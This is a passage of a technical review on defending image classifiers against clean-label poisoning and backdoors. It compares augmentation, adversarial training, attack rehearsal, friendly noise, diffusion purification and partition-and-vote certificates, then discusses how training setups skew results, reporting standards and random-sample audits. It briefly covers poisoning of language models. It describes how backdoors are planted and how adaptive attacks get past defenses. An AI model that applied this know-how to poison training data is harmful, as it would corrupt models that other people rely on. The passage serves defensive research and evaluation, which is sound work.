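|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, low noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, high noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

Only the weaker defenses come close to the claim in the paper's title that accuracy does not fall. Two-image mixup, CutMix and cutout each lowered accuracy by about half a point, but the ordinary attack still succeeded 45% to 75% of the time. The two augmentations that reduced the attack's success rate to 5% lowered accuracy by four to six points.

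MaxUp was the only augmentation that still stopped most attempts of the adaptive attack. DP-SGD with high noise also stopped most of them, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Four-image mixup gave almost complete protection against the ordinary attack but failed against the adaptive one more than half the time. The adaptive attack appears to do worse than the ordinary one against CutMix, but with about 20 attempts per figure, that difference could be chance. The number of attempts is also unclear, since 1% and 81.25% can't be shares of 20 single attempts. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix holds up better than mixup because the attacker can't predict where the cut will fall.

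Strong augmentation also did little against the *Sleeper Agent* backdoor. Liu and colleagues report that it lowered the attack's success rate from 83.5% to 69.8%.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training began as a defense against people who alter test images. At each step, the defender searches for the small change to a training image that raises the model's loss the most, then trains on the altered image with its correct label:

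minimize over θ: average of max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

The model learns to ignore small changes, including the kind that moves a poisoned frog in among the airplanes.

Peri and colleagues tried this with ε at 8 on their convex polytope poisons. It stopped 98.6% of the attacks, but test accuracy averaged 85.2%, compared with 93.9% for Deep k-NN, which stopped all of them. A defender who isn't worried about altered test images would lose almost nine points of accuracy for slightly worse protection.

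The attacker in that test computed the poisons on separate networks, apparently trained in the ordinary way. Some attacks may therefore have failed only because the victim's features differed from what the attacker expected, and an attacker who expected adversarial training might do better.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that adversarial training kept a backdoor's success rate between 0% and 5%. It also proposes using the robust model's error on slightly altered training images to detect a poisoned dataset. This error rose from 9% to 41% as the share of poisons grew, so a defender who expects a low error could reject a dataset that produces a high one. The error would probably rise less with clean-label poisons, because a robust model struggles to fit a truck labeled "bird" but can fit a real bird with that label while ignoring the attacker's alteration.

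### Rehearsing the attack during training

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, replaced these general-purpose alterations with actual poisons. Several of them had helped design gradient matching. Their method does the following with each small batch of training images:

1. It splits the batch at random, with about three quarters of the images playing the poisons and the rest playing the targets.
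2. It picks a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the pretend poisons.
3. It runs a short poisoning attack, altering the pretend poisons so that training on them would push the targets toward the wrong label.
4. It trains the model on all of the images with their correct labels.

The defender has an advantage over a real attacker because it can compute poisons for the network in its current state, while the attacker has to guess what the victim's network will look like. The defense needs five steps of the attack, compared with 250 in the original attack.

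The attacks in the table were adaptive where possible. The strongest attacker that Geiping and colleagues found had trained a network with exactly the same defense and settings as the victim. For attacks on a pretrained network, the attacker knew the defended network itself.

| Attack | What the victim trained | Success without defense | Success with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
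| Bullseye polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% |
| Convex polytope | Setup of Zhu and colleagues | 90% | 40% |

The defense was weakest against the convex polytope attack, although that result has a standard error of 16 points. In each row, the defender rehearsed the same kind of attack that the attacker then used, which a real defender couldn't count on. However, rehearsing gradient matching also protected against most of the other attacks. It cut the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate to 3.3%, lower than rehearsing that backdoor itself did.

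Geiping and colleagues also plotted the feature space of a defended model. Some poisons still lay near the target, but the model assigned them to the target's class despite their labels. It treated a poisoned frog among the airplanes as a mislabeled airplane, so the decision boundary didn't move to fit the frog label.

Defending a network trained from scratch against gradient matching lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and lengthened training from 16 minutes to about four and a quarter hours. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with twice as many passes through the data, accuracy fell less, from 93.5% to 91.3%.

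Filters can still be the better choice when poisons form an obvious group. Spectral signatures and activation clustering each stopped all 20 attacks in a test that used 500 bullseye polytope poisons and trained only the last layer. Accuracy stayed above 91%, and neither filter took more than ten minutes. However, Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisons, which the rehearsal method does not need.

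The idea of rehearsal also explains the results for mixup and CutMix, because each augmentation prepares the model for one kind of alteration. Rehearsing an attack that overlays a faint copy of the target on each poison, as in *Poison Frogs*, amounts to mixup, while rehearsing one that pastes on a patch from another image amounts to CutMix.

Geiping and colleagues tested training methods against two 4-by-4 triggers, a noisy checkerboard and a Firefox logo, each stamped on 5% of the training set. Training with random noise patches cut the checkerboard's success rate from 70% to 30%, but it cut the logo's only from 80% to 66%. CutMix cut both to about 26% with almost no loss of accuracy. Searching for the worst possible patch took more than six hours and did no better than CutMix, even on the checkerboard.

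### Friendly noise

Liu and colleagues wanted much of the same protection without the long training time. Their method trains the network normally for about five passes through the data, then looks for the largest noise that each image can carry without changing the model's prediction. For an image *x*, it chooses noise *n* to minimize

*D*(*f*(*x* + *n*), *f*(*x*)) − *a*‖*n*‖

where *f* here gives the predicted class probabilities, *D* measures how much they change, and *a* sets how strongly the method favors larger noise. No pixel may change by more than 16 levels. The rest of the training uses the image plus this fixed "friendly" noise, along with a small amount of random noise that changes every time. Liu and colleagues found that the friendly noise falls mostly on parts of the image where the model is least sensitive to change.

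In 20 gradient-matching attacks with a budget of 16, the success rate fell from 75% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. Training took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for the rehearsal method on the same hardware.

The paper's comparison raises doubts about whether the friendly noise is needed. Random noise alone, drawn uniformly from −32 to +32 levels, also stopped all 20 attacks and left accuracy at 91.6%. Two other kinds of random noise reduced accuracy more, so adding friendly noise may make the choice of random noise less critical. But the results don't show that it works better than the best random noise alone.

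The method did worse when only the last layer was trained. Bullseye polytope attacks still succeeded 35% of the time and feature collision attacks 30%, while accuracy dropped from 92% to 79%. The earlier layers were fixed, so the model couldn't learn new features less sensitive to the poisons.

An attacker can design poisons that work under a typical pattern of random noise, much as existing attacks cope with random flips and crops. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that an attacker can't plan for the noise because there are too many possible patterns to consider. In their test, *Sleeper Agent* succeeded 21.5% of the time against the defense, and versions designed with the noise in mind succeeded about 31% of the time. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of eight or nine points, so the difference could be chance or a real improvement. The adaptive attacks still remained far below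 the 83.5% success rate without a defense.

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients instead of the pixels, and it reduced accuracy far more. In the same gradient-matching tests, it limited the attack's success rate to 5%, but the model classified only 75.7% of test images correctly. Geiping and colleagues found that bullseye polytope, when only the last layer was trained, still succeeded 85% of the time at a noise level that cut accuracy to 69.8%.

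### Purification with generative models

Purification alters every image before training starts. A typical method adds random noise, then restores a clean-looking picture with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The noise is meant to overwhelm the poison so that the diffusion model restores only what belongs in an ordinary image.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, prove part of this. Let *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ be the distributions of poisoned and clean images after *t* rounds of noise. The difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, never grows:

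d/d*t* *D*(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ) ≤ 0

Enough noise makes poisoned and clean images nearly impossible to tell apart, but it also makes frogs hard to distinguish from airplanes. The theorem doesn't establish whether the poison disappears before the frog becomes unrecognizable. Wang and colleagues found that fine-grained perturbations vanish quickly, while smoother ones need more noise, which damages the images. They therefore add only a moderate amount of noise and use an extra step to weaken the remaining poison.

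The diffusion model also needs clean data to train on. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier methods for assuming access to 20% or even all of the clean training data. Their own method uses less than 5%, copied many times to make a larger set. They studied a different kind of clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters every training image to ruin the overall accuracy of the model trained on them, so their results don't show how well the method stops a targeted attack.

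*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes a purifier that breaks an image into parts, replaces each part's representation with the nearest of 512 learned patterns, and rebuilds the image from those patterns. A slight alteration usually doesn't change which pattern is nearest, so it doesn't appear in the rebuilt image. In tests with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rates of two targeted attacks, gradient matching and bullseye polytope, fell to 0%, and accuracy stayed above 91%. The researchers trained the purifier on the poisoned dataset itself, so it needed no clean images.

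JPEG compression, which also rounds away fine detail, held attack success to between 0% and 1.78% in the same tests. It was nearly as effective as a 300-million-parameter model, so these poisons must be very fragile. These results are weak evidence of how either defense would perform against an attacker who expects the images to be compressed or purified. Wang and colleagues note that, for the attacks they study, attackers have already found ways around JPEG compression and other simple transformations.

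Published results are also hard to compare unless researchers describe the purifier in detail. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses PureGen, which purifies images with diffusion models or energy-based models, another type of generative model. The survey recommends that researchers report the type of purifier, the amount of noise, the number of steps and the rule for discarding an image.

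### Certificates from partition and vote

Unlike these methods, the one in Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) guarantees that a new attack will fail, as long as the number of poisons is small. It divides the training set into *k* groups, trains a separate classifier on each group, and returns the class that gets the most votes. Each image's group depends only on its own contents. For photographs, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by *k*.

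An added poison goes into one group and leaves the others unchanged. Training is deterministic, with a fixed order and fixed random seeds, so the classifiers trained on the other groups don't change either. One added poison can therefore change at most one vote.

Suppose the winning class has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂. The worst a poison can do is move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap by two. After *r* poisons, the gap is at least *n*₁ − *n*₂ − 2*r*, so the prediction is safe from any

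*r* ≤ (*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2

where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. Other classes can be checked in the same way.

In an example with 50 classifiers, 28 vote "airplane" for a test image, 9 vote "frog", and the other 13 are split among the remaining classes. The prediction is safe from nine added poisons, because even if each one switched a vote from "airplane" to "frog", "airplane" would still lead 19 to 18. A tenth could put "frog" ahead 19 to 18. The attacker can work out which group each poison will join, but this doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that every poison changes a different vote.

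Altering an image already in the dataset counts as two changes, removing the original and adding the new version, because the two versions may have different pixel sums and so belong to different groups. The airplane prediction is therefore safe against at most four altered images.

The guarantee also applies when the defender has only the poisoned dataset, as is usually the case, because removing an image also changes at most one vote. If no more than nine of the training images are poisons, a model trained without them would still have predicted "airplane".

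| Dataset | Added or removed images that at least half of test predictions can withstand |
|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Over 500 |
| German traffic signs | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 |

Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Most attacks in this literature use 25 to 500 poisons on that dataset, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them, though they may still fail.

The limit comes from how much data each classifier needs. With 50 groups, each classifier learns from about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 50,000, and every prediction requires running all 50 networks. With more groups, the attacker would have more votes to change, but each classifier would be less accurate, so the vote would be closer. MNIST can be divided much further because digits are easy to learn from a few examples.

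*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat stronger guarantees by using each image to train several classifiers. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is right, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defense when they use the most data-efficient learner. Better guarantees would then have to come mainly from classifiers that need fewer examples, rather than from dividing the data among classifiers differently.

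The guarantee covers backdoors as well as targeted attacks, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger does not work on a model trained without poisons. This assumption may not hold for *Narcissus*, whose trigger is designed to push any input toward the target class. The guarantee also fails if all the classifiers start from a network pretrained on poisoned images, because one poison could then influence every vote.

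Another certificate applies specifically to small changes in correctly labeled images. Levine and Feizi report that, for a training set of 13,007 images of two digits, its largest guarantee allowed a total change equivalent to two pixels across the entire set.

### Generated training images

Some developers enlarge small datasets with images from a diffusion model. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* reports that existing clean-label backdoors often work less well on such images. The researchers generated four new images for each original, poisoned 20% of the target class, and averaged the success rates over six datasets, most of them small.

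| Attack | Poisons made from original images | Poisons made from generated images |
|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 25.3% | 18.4% |
| COMBAT, which trains a network to produce its trigger | 22.7% | 7.9% |
| Simple patch | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Reflections | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| *Sleeper Agent* | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Label-consistent | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| New attack on the generator | – | 71.7% |

Only *Narcissus* and COMBAT succeeded often enough on the original images for their success rates to fall much. The other attacks' rates are so low that ordinary classification mistakes could account for them. The success rate of *Narcissus* fell from 32% to 11% on photographs of pets but stayed at about 75% on celebrity faces.

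The researchers' explanation is similar to the one Turner and colleagues gave for why plain triggers fail on correctly labeled images. A clean model recognized the generated images more confidently than the originals, even with a trigger on them, so learning the trigger helped the victim model less. On one set of ImageNet classes, the clean model's average confidence in the correct class was 0.45 for generated images and 0.33 for originals. On the pets, the figures were 0.30 and 0.29, but both *Narcissus* and COMBAT still lost most of their effect, so something else must have contributed.

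These tests also don't show that generating extra images cleans a poisoned dataset. In the generated-image tests, the original images were clean, and the attacker put the triggers on the new ones. If someone generates images from poisoned photographs scraped from the web, the poisoned originals stay in the training set.

The new attack builds its trigger into the picture during generation, and 20 participants couldn't pick out its poisons any better than chance. It also largely survived a diffusion-based purifier applied to the training images. The attack's success rate fell from 98% to 78% on a CIFAR-10 subset, from 72% to 51% on an ImageNet subset and from 98% to 82% on celebrity faces. These results break the assumption that a diffusion model will remove the trigger as foreign to the image. But the attacker has to control the process that generates the images, which requires much more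 access than posting altered photographs on the web.

### The poisons stay in the dataset

Changing the training doesn't clean the data, which is its main drawback for an auditor. A developer who trains with friendly noise may get a model on which gradient matching never works. But if the developer shares the dataset, the attack could succeed three times out of four against the next person who trains on it in the ordinary way. The developer can't warn that person which images to avoid or trace the poisons to a source, because the method doesn't identify any poisons.

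Purification is a partial exception, since the developer can share the purified copies. But those copies may have lost detail, and they protect the next user only if the purifier removed the poison. Anyone who goes back to the original files, perhaps for sharper images, still gets the poisons.

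## How the training setup changes attack and defense results

Developers can weaken poisons without meaning to, because an attack's success depends on the network they choose, the size of their dataset and the random flips and crops used to train most image models. A published success rate therefore applies to one training setup and may be far too high or too low for another.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, measured how large these effects are. They rebuilt the original CIFAR-10 tests of four clean-label attacks, then varied the setups. Each of their figures comes from about 100 trials with randomly chosen targets and classes, whereas three of the original papers used 10 to 50 trials on CIFAR-10.

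The original experiments used very different setups. Feature collision used 50 poisons against AlexNet, a small, older network, with all layers being trained. Convex polytope used five poisons against a ResNet-18 with only the last layer being trained, on 50 images per class. The label-consistent backdoor used 500 poisons against a network trained from scratch, and the hidden-trigger backdoor used 800 poisons against another AlexNet with only the last layer being trained.

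| Setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden-trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Augmentation, Adam optimizer | 42% | 37% | – | – |
| Augmentation, SGD optimizer | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Perturbation budget of 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pretraining on other images | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
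| Network the attacker didn't use | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

The label-consistent attack shows no change in the last row because its original test already used a different network from the attacker's.

### Flips, crops and the optimizer

Ordinary augmentation nearly eliminated the label-consistent backdoor. The poisons and the test images both had a 3-by-3 patch in the lower right corner. A flip moves the patch to the lower left, and a crop can shift it or cut it off, so the patch appears less often in the position the attacker will use. Augmentation also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 87% to 95%. When a model can recognize more birds from the bird itself, the patch is less useful for classifying them.

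In the other three attacks, Schwarzschild and colleagues added augmentation to the pretraining, before the poisons entered the training set, so it can't have disturbed the poisons and must have changed the network's features. They don't explain how. A likely explanation is that a more accurate network keeps its classes farther apart, so the same pixel change no longer moves a poisoned ship as far toward the frogs.

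The evidence about the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is weaker. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps in proportion to the gradient, while Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison. But when both optimizers were used with augmentation, SGD lowered the success rate only for the convex polytope attack. Feature collision did slightly better with SGD, though the difference could be due to chance.

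Even the convex polytope drop is uncertain. The main text reports 19.09% and the appendix 12%, and the list of trained networks contains no ResNet-18 trained with Adam. The paper does not explain what causes the effect.

### A tighter perturbation budget

Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7% when no pixel could change by more than 8 levels. The original attack had no such limit, and some of the images it produced were hardly clean-label poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an image of a cat that the attack had altered beyond recognition.

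Convex polytope lost only eight points when its limit fell from 25.5 to 8, perhaps because no single poison has to reach the target. The label-consistent attack lost 76 points when its limit was halved. In that test the limit covered the patch as well as the rest of the image, so the poisons gave the model only a very faint patch to learn.

### Pretraining on the same images

In three of the original setups, the researchers fine-tuned the network on clean images it had already trained on. This should help the attacker, because the network makes almost no errors on those images, so most of the gradient during fine-tuning comes from the poisons. The setup is also unrealistic, since developers usually fine-tune a network to teach it something new.

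Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Three of the four attack success rates fell, which led them to suggest that the attacks may not work as advertised in realistic transfer learning.

However, this test also replaced the AlexNets with a ResNet-18, and that change alone had already cut the success rate of feature collision to 4% and of the hidden-trigger backdoor to 18%. The new rates, 16% and 25%, are higher. Convex polytope, which had used a ResNet-18 from the start, rose from 88% to 100%. The overlap may have helped the original attacks, but these results don't show it. The CIFAR-100 networks were also trained with augmentation, so even the comparison between ResNet-18s changes both the pretraining images and the augmentation.

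### What the attacker knows about the features

Feature-space attacks work best when the victim uses a frozen feature extractor that the attacker also has, because each poison then keeps exactly the features the attacker gave it. A different extractor would give the same poisons different features.

Training from scratch is even harder to attack because the victim's features don't exist when the attacker makes the poisons. These features develop from random weights and change throughout training, partly in response to the poisons, so an attack aimed at a position in feature space has no fixed target. Gradient matching works better because it targets the weight updates instead.

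Schwarzschild and colleagues turned these cases into standard tests. Every attack has a budget of 8 and uses the same random selection of targets and base images, and backdoors may use any 5-by-5 patch. In the CIFAR-10 transfer test, the victim freezes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisons. The attacker has one network, and the researchers test the poisons on it and two others. The from-scratch test uses all of CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons. The Tiny ImageNet tests use 250 poisons, and in the transfer version the network is pretrained on half the classes and fine-tuned on the rest.

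| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unseen networks | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, known network | Tiny ImageNet, unseen networks | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
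| Label-consistent | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned, bullseye polytope's success rate falls from 85% to 8.5% to 2.3% as the attacker knows less about the features. The 26% for gradient matching is an average over three victim networks: 45% on the ResNet-18 that the attacker had, 25% on a MobileNetV2 and 8% on a VGG11. The appendix gives somewhat different transfer figures for the same tests, such as 24% instead of 33% for convex polytope on the known network.

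Training from scratch doesn't always stop feature-space attacks. Bullseye polytope still succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) on Tiny ImageNet. This may be because the 250 poisons would fill half of a 500-image class there, while 500 poisons fill only a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can also compute the poisons on several networks at once. With 250 poisons in the CIFAR-10 transfer test, this raised feature collision's success rate on unseen networks from 17% to 69%.

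### Dataset size at a fixed poisoning rate

Papers usually express the number of examples an attacker can poison as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept that percentage at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, leaving the rest of each attack's original setup unchanged.

| Poisons / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden-trigger |
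|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 25 / 2,500 | 67% | 98% | 2% | 43% |
| 100 / 10,000 | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex polytope looks like the strongest attack in the first row and the weakest in the last. For the label-consistent backdoor, the number of poisons probably matters more than their share of the training set, because a network needs enough examples of a patch to learn it.

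A larger dataset also puts more clean images of the target's true class near the target, which keeps the decision boundary in place. This could explain why convex polytope became less successful, but not why feature collision became more successful with the same clean images present. Neither attack followed its earlier trend in the standard transfer test. Convex polytope peaked at 33% with 25 poisons and fell to 4% with 500, while feature collision fluctuated between 2% and 23%.

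Work on language models has also found that the number of poisons can matter more than the percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes an attack on Pythia-6.9b, an openly available model, at different points in its training. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches no matter how much clean text the model had already seen.

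Batch size, the number of examples in each training step, can change an attack's success even when the poisons stay the same. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports that, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, average attack success fell from over 80% to under 5% as the batch size rose from 1 to 32. A poison determines the whole update when it is the only example in the batch, but clean examples dilute its effect in a batch of 32. A higher learning rate can also weaken an attack. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studies models that several parties train together, and reports that a tenfold increase in the honest parties' learning rate lowered a dirty-label backdoor's peak success by 13 percentage points.

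### The gradient-matching results for SAGE

Changing the training recipe can also make a defense look better or worse than it is. Han and colleagues' gradient-matching results for SAGE and four other defenses may be an example. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and a budget of 8.

| Defense | Images removed | Poisons among them | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
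| None | 0 | 0 | 75% | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 205 | 19 | 10% | 89.7% |
| SAGE | 844 | 482 | 5% or less | 89.8% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 24 | 20% | 89.1% |
| EPIC | 19,405 | 58 | 10% | 87.9% |
| Confusion training | Not reported | Not reported | 10% | 90.4% |

Deep k-NN removed 0.4% of the training set, and accuracy fell by more than five points. EPIC removed almost a hundred times as many images, but accuracy fell only about two points more than with Deep k-NN. If deletion caused these losses, accuracy should depend much more on how many images each defense removed. All five defended models had accuracies between 87.9% and 90.4%, which suggests that they shared some other difference from the undefended model.

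Other experiments in the same paper support the same conclusion. When the victim retrained only the last layer, Deep k-NN removed 252 images in a bullseye polytope test and accuracy stayed at about 95%. In the backdoor tests, where Han and colleagues trained every ResNet-18 from scratch with the same recipe, SAGE lowered accuracy by at most half a point on the three *Wicked Oddities* attacks and by 2.4 points on *Narcissus*.

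For gradient matching, the paper says that the victim trained from scratch for 200 passes with SGD, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128. It gives this recipe for models trained after filtering and doesn't say whether the undefended models used it too. It also doesn't mention augmentation or a schedule for lowering the learning rate, although the backdoor recipe includes both. The undefended accuracy of 94.9% is close to what Schwarzschild and colleagues got from a ResNet-18 with augmentation, and the defended accuracies lie between that and the 87.1% they got without it. A difference in augmentation or learning-rate schedule could therefore explain the gap between the undefended and defended accuracies.

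It is also unclear how much of the drop in attack success came from the defenses. Success fell from 75% to 10%, or from 15 of 20 trials to two, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Deep k-NN might have found many of the few poisons that mattered, since Yang and colleagues found that most gradient-matching poisons contribute nothing. But a change in training procedure might also explain the drop, because the attacker in this test makes poisons for a known procedure, and they may fail under another. Missing augmentation alone would be a surprising cause, because adding augmentation usually weakened the attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested.

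The paper doesn't establish whether the defended and undefended models were trained the same way. Training on the complete poisoned dataset with the recipe used after filtering would separate the recipe's effect from the filters'. If the attack still succeeds about 75% of the time, the filters account for the defense's success. If it falls to 10% with every poison in place, Deep k-NN contributed little. Deleting 205 random images under the same recipe would then show whether it matters which images the defense removes. Dey and Islam avoid this ambiguity in their study of wrong labels by stating that every defended and undefended run used the same recipe.

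### How researchers test defenses

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, almost all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Around 5% of the papers reported running time, and nine of the 183 reported how stealthy the attacks were. The review also found that researchers rarely test clean-label attacks, though it gives no count.

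About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This seems inconsistent with the claim in the review's introduction that researchers almost never test defenses this way. The defenses in these papers also didn't necessarily withstand the adaptive attacker.

Many papers leave out the figures needed to judge how much a defense harms a model's normal performance. At AI conferences, about 65% of papers reported attack success, but only 48% reported accuracy on clean images. At security conferences, 80% reported attack success and 39% reported clean accuracy. Most papers also didn't discuss how the defense affects a model that hasn't been attacked.

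Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with about 15 defenses at their default settings. Meta-Sift was the only defense that worked well on the full ImageNet, where it kept accuracy at about 71% and cut attack success to nearly zero. On CIFAR-100, it left accuracy at 12.6% even without an attack. The researchers acknowledge that the default settings probably made several defenses perform worse than they could.

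The ImageNet result also provides no evidence about clean-label attacks, because *Narcissus*, the only one tested, succeeded less than 2% of the time there without any defense. One class is about a thousandth of ImageNet, so even poisoning the whole class gives a very low poisoning rate. On CIFAR-100, *Narcissus* succeeded 47% to 84% of the time, depending on the network.

Results can also vary when nothing in the setup changes. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times for each defense. Accuracy was stable for most defenses, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half.

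### What a usable result reports

To use an attack or defense result, readers need to know the full training setup: the network, starting weights, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, number of epochs and augmentation. They also need to know whether the defended and undefended models were trained with the same setup. For a fine-tuned model, they need to know which layers were trained, what data the network was pretrained on and whether the attacker had a copy of that network.

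A low attack success rate means more when it comes from more trials. At 95% confidence, an attack that fails in all 20 trials could still have a true success rate of almost 17%, while for one that fails in all 100, the upper limit is below 4%. Success rates with and without the defense should be reported together and measured on the same targets, because stopping an attack that was already failing is little evidence that a defense works.

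Researchers also need to report how many clean images and poisons the defense removed, how the retrained model performs, and what happens after removing the same number of random images instead. Accuracy on a dataset without poisons matters too, because an auditor usually doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the data.

A report of the adaptive test should include what the attacker knew, whether the new poisons still worked without the defense, and how often they worked with it. Without the second result, readers can't tell whether the defense stopped the attack or altering the poisons had already ruined it, as it did for *Narcissus* in the Meta-Sift tests.

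## What a sample audit can show about rare poisons

An auditor who can't check every image in a large dataset can check a random sample instead. When poisons are rare, the sample may not contain any, and even if it contains some, the auditor may not recognize them.

### Drawing at least one poison

If a share *p* of the images are poisons, a randomly drawn image is clean with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that a sample of *n* images contains no poison is

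(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one poison, this has to be 0.05 or less, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of that fraction is very close to −3, and for small *p* the bottom is very close to −*p*, which gives

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Suppose *p* is 0.01%, roughly the share of a scraped image dataset that an attacker could control by buying expired domains. The auditor then needs to sample about 30,000 images to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poison. A sample that size contains three poisons on average. With 10,000 images, the chance of drawing at least one falls to 63%.

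The formula works only if the auditor draws at random from the whole dataset, so the first 30,000 files in a folder are not a valid sample. The dataset must also be much larger than the sample. In CIFAR-10, 0.01% is five images, and an auditor who never draws the same image twice needs to check about 22,500 images.

### Reviewers who miss most poisons

Drawing a poison doesn't help if the reviewer passes it. If the reviewer's recall is *s*, the chance that a random image is a poison and the reviewer flags it is *ps*, so the requirement becomes

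*n* ≈ 3/(*ps*)

Annotators in the Meta-Sift study caught less than 14% of image-only poisons. With *s* at 14% and *p* at 0.01%, the auditor needs to inspect about 214,000 images, which would take roughly 300 hours at five seconds each. The sample would contain about 21 poisons, and the auditor would flag about three of them.

This calculation treats every poison as equally likely to be caught, but the 14% is an average over five attacks. Suppose reviewers caught 70% of the poisons from one attack and none from the other four. The average would still be 14%, but reviewers would miss those four attacks however large the sample was.

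The rate may not apply to other datasets either, because Zeng and colleagues measured it only on CIFAR-10. A reviewer who sees one poison in every 10,000 images, instead of one in ten, may also become less attentive and catch a smaller share of them.

### False alarms

The annotators also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. At that rate, a sample of 30,000 images with three poisons would produce about 2,700 false alarms, and the reviewers would probably miss the poisons.

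A flag therefore says very little about an image. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that the image is a poison by the recall divided by the false-positive rate:

0.14 / 0.0913 ≈ 1.5

The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 6,500, a factor of about 1.5. That factor is an upper limit at these rates because 14% is an upper limit on the average recall.

In the sample of 214,000, the reviewers would flag about three real poisons along with 19,600 clean images. They would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one poison, but the auditor would need a second, more reliable check to find out which flagged images are poisoned. One such check is to compare each flagged image with a trusted original, which an auditor of scraped data rarely has.

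Disease surveys can allow for false positives without determining which results are false. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes setting a maximum number of positive tests. If the survey doesn't exceed that number, investigators can conclude that the disease is rarer than a chosen level. For a tapeworm survey of 500 people, *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* sets the limit at fewer than 15 positives. It warns that investigators who overestimate the number of false positives will set the limit too high and may wrongly declare a region free of disease.

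This method won't work with the reviewers' error rates. Poisons at 0.01% would add only about one flag to the 19,600 expected from a clean sample of 214,000, while chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about 130. The auditor would need about 38 billion images to tell a poisoned dataset from a clean one by counting flags, with a 5% risk of error either way. That figure assumes the auditor knows the false-positive rate exactly. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in that rate would shift the expected count for 214,000 images by 214.

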